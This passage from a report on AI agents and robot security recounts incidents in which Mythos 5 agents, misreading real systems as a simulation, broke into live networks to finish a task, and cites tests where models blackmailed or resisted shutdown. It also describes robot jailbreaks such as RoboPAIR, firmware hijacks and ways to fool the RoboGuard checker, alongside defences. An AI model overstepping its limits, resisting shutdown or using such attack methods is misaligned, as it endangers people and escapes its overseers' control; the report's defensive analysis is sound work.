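In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. In September it still identified the configuration error as the immediate cause, but also found two faults in the models' behaviour. They tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They were also reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions to complete the task.

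Several experiments with Mythos 5 support this conclusion. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its commands from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to publish the package. It abandoned its original way of publishing only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

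Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder to stay within the exercise, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A safety rule given to a robot's agent at the start of a long job might likewise become less effective, though Anthropic did not test robots.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were serious but did not represent a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It considers incidents like these unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models were running without the filters Anthropic applies to its released models. Anthropic found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

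Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it now believes it was a mistake to leave out some exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, such as accepting that a task was impossible. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict how the models behave in normal use.

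Anthropic was judging its own models and relied heavily on AI graders, so an outside check matters. It has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. The AI Security Institute has reported a similar incident of its own. In 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

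None of these incidents involved a robot, but the same behaviour could easily lead an agent to misuse one. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a parcel has reached a warehouse, and the warehouse's camera is offline. If a robot dog on the same network accepts commands without a login, the agent could walk it to the shelves and take a picture. It would have taken over the robot just to answer a question, and it might not have checked whether anyone was in the way.

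Getting into a robot would not require much skill. Anthropic's models got into real systems through weak passwords and services with no login, and many robots have the same weaknesses. Developers often test robot software in simulation before running it on the robot. An agent that wrongly concluded it was still in simulation could do more harm, because it might treat a person in the camera image as part of the test.

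### The agent acts on aims of its own

An agent might also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, warns that a misaligned agent could attack its owner without being told to. The company cites 2025 tests by Anthropic in which agents based on 16 leading models engaged in blackmail or assisted corporate espionage. In some experiments, including on a robot, models have resisted being switched off.

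Researchers design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do under pressure, not how often they would do it. The behaviour can also be hard to tell apart from overstepping, because an agent that interferes with its user to finish a job may have no aim beyond the job. There would be stronger evidence of a separate aim if an agent kept pursuing the same goal across tasks that gave it no reason to.

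As of December 2026, we had found no case of an AI agent taking over a robot on its own initiative. A case could have gone unnoticed, since two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's models did not detect the intrusions until Anthropic told them. An owner would probably notice a robot walking away, but might not notice an agent looking through its camera.

### What a misused robot could do

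The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. The ratings below cover misuse by anyone, including researchers demonstrating an attack.

| Harm | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and listening | Demonstrated | An agent doing this without a person's direction |
| Misleading people who trust the robot | Partly demonstrated | Harm to someone who didn't know about the test |
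| Moving dangerously | Demonstrated by human attackers, inferred for AI agents | An agent breaking into a robot and then using it to hurt someone |
| Entering other networks | Partly demonstrated | An intruder using a robot to break into another system |
| Spreading to other robots | Partly demonstrated | Spread outside a demonstration |

Azdoufal's access to the cameras and microphones of strangers' DJI Romo vacuums is the clearest example of surveillance. One person can't watch 7,000 cameras at once. An AI model that interprets images could search their video for an empty house or a particular person, though nobody did this in the Romo case.

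The evidence that a robot could mislead people comes mainly from Eiliko, which falsely told a reporter that their parents had died. The reporter was taking part in the test and knew not to believe it, but a child or a confused care-home resident might believe such a claim, particularly if the robot had been truthful for months.

Security researchers have made a hijacked robot move violently. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes an attack that Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy demonstrated on a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, and under Qu's command it rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao said it had taken the team an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot made by Deep Robotics.

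heise online's *39C3* describes another demonstration by Darknavy's researchers, who spent two weeks altering a humanoid's firmware. They taught the robot dangerous movements, and on hearing a code word it threw hard punches at a test dummy. These demonstrations show what the machines can do physically, but people planned and directed both.

Accidents show that such movements can hurt people. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer, causing pain. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a larger humanoid that moved erratically during a test, knocked over the computer controlling it, and stopped only when its power was shut off completely. Both accounts are AI-generated summaries of news reports.

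A misused robot could also help an attacker get into other systems. The Shark vacuum flaw exposed Wi-Fi passwords, and the agent installed on a G1 mapped Unitree's servers, but neither experiment included breaking into another system. Laflamme tested whether an attack could spread between robots, using two G1s in one room. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that hijacked robots also spread attacks to other robots at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai.

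### How hard a walking humanoid can hit

A rough calculation shows why even a slow humanoid can be dangerous. The energy of a moving object is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. The G1 weighs about 41 kg, according to Laflamme. If it walks at an assumed 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is:

½ × 41 × 1² = 20.5 joules

This is about the energy of a 2 kg bag of flour that has fallen a metre.

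ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets limits for contact with different parts of the body. For a brief impact on the chest, the limit is 280 newtons. The specification treats the chest as a spring that resists with 25 newtons for each millimetre of compression, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The energy needed to reach the force limit is therefore:

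280² ÷ (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

The walking G1 has about 13 times that much energy, but the person's body doesn't absorb all of it. Suppose the robot walks into a 70 kg adult who is free to move, and the two then move together. By conservation of momentum, about 7.6 joules remain in their shared motion. The other 12.9 joules, still about eight times the limit, go into compressing the person and the robot. To stay within the limit under these assumptions, the robot could walk no faster than about 0.35 metres per second.

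Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily mean an injury, because the specification aims to prevent pain as well as serious harm. The calculation also treats the robot as a single solid block, while in a real collision its joints would give way and absorb some of the energy. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the push of the motors and the possibility that the person is trapped against a wall, and the limits for the head are much lower than for the chest.

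Kinetic energy depends more on speed than on weight. The G1 humanoid would have 82 joules at 2 metres per second, while a Go2, which weighs only 15 kg, would have about 92 joules at its top speed of 3.5 metres per second. If the G1 toppled and its centre of mass dropped by half a metre, it would release about 200 joules, so an attacker might do more damage by making a humanoid fall on someone than by walking it into them.

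### What limits the harm

Whether a movement is harmful depends on where the robot is. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that an order to move forward may be safe in an open space but catastrophic near a person or a drop. An attacker who controls a robot in a locked, empty laboratory can damage equipment but can't hurt anyone until somebody comes in. In a nursery or on a crowded staircase, the robot could hurt someone just by walking.

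Battery life limits how long an attacker can keep a robot moving. An untethered humanoid needs recharging after a few hours at most. Battery life limits surveillance less, because a robot vacuum returns to its dock to recharge and a robot can record sound while standing still.

A robot's strength and dexterity limit what it can do with objects. It may be heavy enough to knock someone over but unable to lift much or grip firmly. Current models also struggle with delicate work, as their attempts to load a dishwasher showed. Picking a lock would be much harder than pushing a pan off a stove. But many harmful acts need little precision, and a human attacker could take control of the robot when a model failed.

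A robot can harm people nearby, but they can also stop it, as the organiser of Project Fetch did with the Go2. Stopping a 41 kg humanoid with swinging arms would be more dangerous, and people would need to know how to cut its power. An attacker could also choose a time when no one was around to stop it.

### How soon, and from whom

Anthropic's robotics researchers believe that AI agents will soon be able to act in the physical world. Ilie and colleagues write that "we are plausibly entering the early era of physical agentic AI", in which models can use off-the-shelf machines fairly easily for limited purposes. Berman and colleagues argue that a fixed robot arm controlled by a language model is already a plausible product for laboratories and light manufacturing. They think even modest improvements in object handling are relevant to safety.

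On this view, the danger is near because most of the necessary abilities already exist separately. Models can break into networks, learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in minutes and take harmful shortcuts on ordinary tasks. No experiment has shown one agent doing all of this in sequence. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models and benefits if people think they are capable, though its account of the four incidents was unflattering.

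One reason to see human attackers as the main danger is that people chose the target and directed the attack in the robot takeovers known so far. Human attackers also have motives, such as theft, spying or revenge, that Anthropic did not find in its models.

Writing about computer networks for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar similarly argues that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face reflects a failure of containment more than a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. The argument applies fairly well to robots, because a robot that doesn't require a login is open to both thieves and overstepping agents, and requiring one keeps both out.

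Current evidence suggests that people are the main danger, including those who use AI agents to carry out attacks. An agent taking over a robot by itself is a smaller risk today, but that risk could grow even if the number of attackers does not. An agent that oversteps while trying to finish a task could misuse any robot that accepts its commands, without the motive or chosen target that a human attacker needs. Each robot that an owner connects to a general-purpose agent creates another opportunity for such misuse.

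## Securing the robot, the network and the agent

Ordinary security measures can close the services used in most known robot takeovers. They don't help against someone who speaks to the robot, and they don't limit an agent the owner has already connected. Those cases call for checks on the model's plans, limits on the agent, and a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on its software.

### Logins, keys and updates

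| Defence on the robot | Path it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A login on every command service | Orders from strangers on the same network or within Bluetooth range | Stolen logins, an owner's infected phone, speech and signs |
| A separate key for each robot | Using a secret from one robot against the others | A cloud service that gives keys to the wrong person |
| Signed updates | Installing altered software through the update channel | Flaws in the maker's own software |
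| Settings pages closed to the network by default | Other devices rewriting the system prompt | Malicious software on the computer that runs the robot |
| ROS 2's security tools | Outsiders reading or sending messages on the robot's internal bus | Stolen credentials and false sensor readings |

Akingbola and colleagues propose six repairs for the Reachy Mini Lite, in order of priority:

1. The settings program should require a login token, a secret that the owner's browser stores after the first use and sends with each request.
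2. The settings page should accept connections only from the robot's own PC unless the owner decides to open it.
3. The program should check which website a request comes from, which would block the malicious web page that saved a new personality.
4. It should record every personality change, with the network address behind it, and tell the owner immediately.
5. Each personality file should carry a cryptographic seal that reveals unauthorised changes.
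6. The memory function should reject sensitive data itself instead of relying on the model to do so.

They expect the login to add negligible delay and leave the owner's routine unchanged. They published sample code for the login and the website check, but do not report attacking a repaired robot. The repairs would probably be weaker against malicious software on the PC, which might be able to copy the token or the secret behind the seal.

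Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, contrasts Unitree's robots, which share credentials, with Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, which has a separate key for each machine. The comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so it doesn't show that Spot is hard to break into. Separate keys mostly add work for the maker, which has to install a different one in every robot.

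The maker signs an update by attaching a code that only its private key can produce, and the robot rejects software without a valid code. Two of the consumer robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested lacked this protection. The Hypershell exoskeleton's updates had only a checksum, which catches accidental errors, but anyone can change the software and recalculate the checksum. The HOBOT window cleaner accepted harmless test data through its update channel without checking for a signature.

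A signature doesn't show that software is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot must also block downgrades to it. Owners also lose some freedom, because a robot that accepts only the maker's software can't run anyone else's fix once the maker ends support.

### The ROS 2 security tools

ROS 2 runs without authentication by default, but developers can turn on a set of security tools called SROS2. Each program then needs a certificate signed by the system's owner and a file listing the topics it may read or publish. Encryption hides the messages from everyone else on the network.

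*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, a 2022 paper by Deng, Xu and colleagues, reported four flaws in these tools. The researchers wrote a formal description of how ROS 2 programs communicate and used software to search it for sequences of events that broke the security rules. They then confirmed the flaws in simulation and on physical robots. The flaws let a hostile robot in a group send messages without permission, read messages meant for others and shut down the whole system. Open Robotics, which maintained ROS 2, acknowledged the flaws and adopted a mitigation the researchers had suggested.

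The attacker in that study already controlled a robot with a valid certificate. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks with and without valid credentials on a small self-driving vehicle running SROS2. Without credentials, an attacker on the same network couldn't see any of the protected topics. The researchers then stole the vehicle's credentials through a tampered software package, and its programs accepted the attacker as legitimate. The attacker could then make the vehicle brake, accelerate into a crash or drive past a stop sign.

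SROS2 also can't establish whether a message is true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that it protects data only after the data enters the communication system. If someone has caused a sensor to give false readings, those readings are still sent with a valid certificate. Sakib and colleagues suggest that programs also check whether the values they receive are physically plausible.

A bigger problem may be that developers leave the tools off. Sakib and colleagues cite research in which developers disabled the protection because it slowed communication. *SROS2* (2022), which presents the tools, describes ROS 2's security as complex and prone to human error, for instance when developers distribute the permission files.

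### Separating the robot from other devices

Owners can take some measures without waiting for the maker, though each one removes something useful.

| Measure | Path it closes | Cost to the owner | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for robots | Attacks from most infected laptops and phones | A suitable router, some setup work, and switching networks to use the app locally | The computer that controls the robot, the cloud and Bluetooth |
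| Isolation between wireless devices | Attacks from other devices on the same Wi-Fi | The owner's own phone can't contact the robot directly either | The cloud and Bluetooth |
| Bluetooth off after setup | Attacks on the setup channel, including robot-to-robot spread | Turning it on again to change the Wi-Fi details | Wi-Fi and the cloud |
| No internet connection | Attacks through the maker's cloud | No cloud language model, remote control or automatic updates | Anything within radio range |

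Isolating the robot is less inconvenient if the owner's app can connect through the cloud, but the robot's safety then depends more on the maker's servers. A laboratory could instead set its router to let only one computer contact the robots. An attacker who infected that computer could still reach them.

Owners can turn off Bluetooth only if the robot has a setting for it. Makers could have the robot turn Bluetooth off automatically after setup and require someone to press a button on the robot to turn it on again. The owner would have to walk over to the robot whenever the Wi-Fi password changed, but a distant attacker couldn't press the button.

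None of the Wi-Fi measures would cut off a robot with its own mobile data connection, such as the Hookii lawnmower.

### RoboGuard

A login can't prevent every jailbreak, because the person speaking may be someone the robot should obey. RoboGuard checks the model's plan instead. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it after developing the RoboPAIR attack. It works in four steps:

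1. The robot's designer writes general safety rules and describes the robot's functions. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas.
2. As the robot works, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A second language model, which never receives the user's words, reads the map and turns each rule into specific limits. If there is a person in region 3, one limit might be "never go to region 3".
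3. RoboGuard combines the limits into a formula, φ<sub>safe</sub> = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan must satisfy all of them.
4. Conventional software compares the plan with the formula, one action at a time. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that obeys the limits.

The researchers prove mathematically that the fourth step always produces a plan within the limits. The proof doesn't show that the limits are the right ones, since a language model wrote them. RoboGuard's failures arose when the model wrote the limits. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

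The main experiments used a simulated robot with a GPT-4o planner. They tested each attack 210 times, using 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of surroundings.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR prompts prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR adapting to RoboGuard's responses | Not applicable | 2.5% |
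| The same, with access to the map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the safety limits | Not applicable | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The study's headline figure of "below 3%" does not include the last two results. Even 5.2% is a large improvement, but it means a well-informed attacker succeeded about 11 times in 210. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

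On a real Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The sample is small. Even if each attempt against RoboGuard had an independent 8% chance of success, all 35 would fail about one time in twenty.

RoboGuard depends heavily on its second model reasoning step by step. In one set of simulated buildings, removing this reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and also making the model's output more random raised it to 25.7%. Each check takes one model call, compared with 15 for the adaptive attacks.

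### How a checker can fail

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In one real test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore because its map showed nobody, then added a limit once the robot detected someone. If false sensor readings had kept that person off the map, RoboGuard would have had no basis for adding the limit.

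The map might also carry hidden instructions to the second model. Misleading object labels worked on the simulated robot in RIPA, and RoboGuard's model reads object names even though it doesn't read the user's request. The possibility of this attack is an inference from RoboGuard's design, and the RoboGuard experiments did not test it.

Akingbola and colleagues warn about checkers that rely on the robot's system prompt. Such a checker could approve a collision if an attacker edited the prompt to say that any human figures are mannequins. RoboGuard has its own rules, so an attacker would also need access to where those rules are stored.

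Someone with root access to the computer running the checker can change its rules or switch it off. They may also be able to send speed commands straight to the walking controller, leaving no plan to check. It would be safer to run the checker on a separate computer and have the motors accept commands only from that computer. Even then, a checker that judges plans by their destination would need additional rules for raw speed commands.

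Defences against deceptive sensor input are less mature than those for communication links. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, Sabouri rates communication protections at 7 to 9, meaning they are in or close to field use. Most of the sensor defences score 3 to 5, which is still largely experimental.

### Stops and limits that software can't override

A stop button that directly cuts power to the motors works even when an attacker controls the robot's computer. A stop command sent over the network depends on the operator's device, the wireless link and the software that carries it out. An attacker could block it by jamming the radio, disconnecting the operator or altering the software. The command is still useful for accidents.

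Makers can reduce this weakness by making the robot stop when it no longer receives a regular signal from the operator, as would happen if someone jammed the link. But this lets anyone with a jammer stop the robot, and an attacker who can imitate the operator can also imitate the signal.

Stopping is harder for a robot that has to balance. Sabouri explains that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs and fall. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid could drop it on the person who pressed the button. A safer design would lower the robot to the ground, then shortly cut the power using a timer that the main computer can't cancel.

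If the button is on the robot's body, a person has to come within reach of its arms to press it. A wireless button avoids this but needs its own secure radio link.

Speed and force limits can also keep working after a break-in if they are set in a component that the main computer can't reprogram. The Go2's obstacle avoidance can't be relied on in this way, because researchers switched it off by speaking to the robot. For the 50 kg robot in Sabouri's example, lowering the top speed from 3 metres per second to 1 would cut the kinetic energy from 225 joules to 25.

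Lower speeds make a robot less useful. At 0.35 metres per second, the rough limit calculated earlier for walking into an adult's chest, a G1 would take about 29 seconds to cross a ten-metre room. A speed limit also doesn't prevent spying, and a slow humanoid can still fall on someone.

### Limiting an authorised agent

Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor", so they never assume in their analysis that its output is safe. For an agent, this means software outside the model should enforce the agent's permissions.

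For example, the owner of a warehouse robot might let an agent view the camera feed and send the robot to three named places at low speed. The agent wouldn't be allowed to write programs for the robot, change its settings or install updates. If a planted email deceived the agent, the agent could still send the robot to the wrong shelf or photograph the warehouse, but it couldn't disable obstacle avoidance. These limits would also make the agent less helpful when something unexpected happened.

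These permissions work only if the agent has its own login. If it logs in as the owner, the robot can't tell the agent's orders from the owner's and has to allow both or neither.

An owner can also require a person to approve each movement. This works best when the request is short and clear, such as a destination shown on a map. Few owners could judge a long program like the one Opus 4.7 wrote for the Go2 in Project Fetch. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless movements may also not look closely at the next one. Approval slows the robot down too, so it suits occasional errands better than continuous patrols.

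Logs help the owner find out what happened and who ordered it, though they can't stop a movement. They should record the commands the robot received, since an agent's own account may be false. Storing the logs on another computer would make it harder for the agent or an intruder to alter them.

The model's refusals are the least reliable of these limits. Models often comply with hazardous requests, and a safety reminder can lose its effect within a few turns. Permissions enforced by separate software don't weaken this way.

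Training a robot's model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't stop an attacker who can bypass that model. Someone who has broken into the control plane can operate the robot with an open-weight model that has no safeguards, or with a handheld controller. The training is still worthwhile for a robot that talks to the public, because it protects against people who can only control the robot through its model.

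### Defensive AI on robots

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that robots need defensive AI agents. They think rule-based products, including their own company's Robot Immune System, are too static to counter an AI attacker that combines flaws in Bluetooth, cloud services and updates.

The researchers propose an agent that would learn how the robot normally behaves and look for departures, such as unusual Bluetooth connections. It would also write, check and install repairs, such as replacing a shared password or closing a debugging service. Agents on different robots would warn one another about attacks. The researchers present no test of these ideas.

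The case for detection is the strongest, because a monitoring program on the robot could notice an AI-assisted attacker's many failed requests even if the owner wouldn't. Automatic repair is riskier, because an agent that can rewrite the robot's software needs extensive access, which an attacker could gain by deceiving the agent. A faulty repair to the walking controller could also make the robot fall.

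The robot flaws described in the study are a weak reason to give an agent this much power, because makers could have prevented the main ones by requiring a login and giving each robot its own password.

### Legal duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make several of these defences compulsory. According to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it covers hardware and software expected to have a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. That includes almost every robot with a language-model interface.

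The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act take effect on 11 December 2027 (Stanislavova, 2026). Products placed on the EU market from then on must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Makers must also provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Authorities will be able to withdraw products from sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

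These rules would probably stop a company from selling a new robot with an unrepaired flaw like UniPwn, or one whose settings page was open to the network by default. But makers can still sell robots that don't comply for a year. Most makers will assess their own products, while higher-risk products such as firewalls need an independent check. The technical standards are still being published, and the European Commission announced the first on 18 November in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

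The Act's reporting rules already apply, including to products sold earlier. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

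A maker doesn't have to report a flaw under this rule until someone exploits it. The rule would not cover many of the known robot flaws, because researchers demonstrated them and there is no evidence that criminals used them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, nearly eleven months before the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act. RISE's *Webinar*, an event notice from the Swedish research institute, describes the regulation's stricter requirements for safety, cybersecurity and functions that use AI. According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, new machines will have to identify the software they need to operate safely and keep evidence of every intervention in it, authorised or not. These records could help investigators tell whether an intruder had altered a robot's software before an accident.

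The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated the ISO/TS 15066 guidance on contact between robots and people. The standard doesn't cover consumer or service robots, so it offers little guidance for a robot dog in a home or a humanoid that greets visitors. It isn't legally binding in itself, but regulators and customers can require companies to follow it.

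US measures on connected devices are narrower. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a voluntary security label for wireless consumer products. California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features since January 2020. If a device allows logins from outside the local network, its maker can comply by giving each unit a unique password or by making the owner create a new login before first use. That provision doesn't directly address Bluetooth setup or an open service on a home network, which would fall under the law's general requirement.
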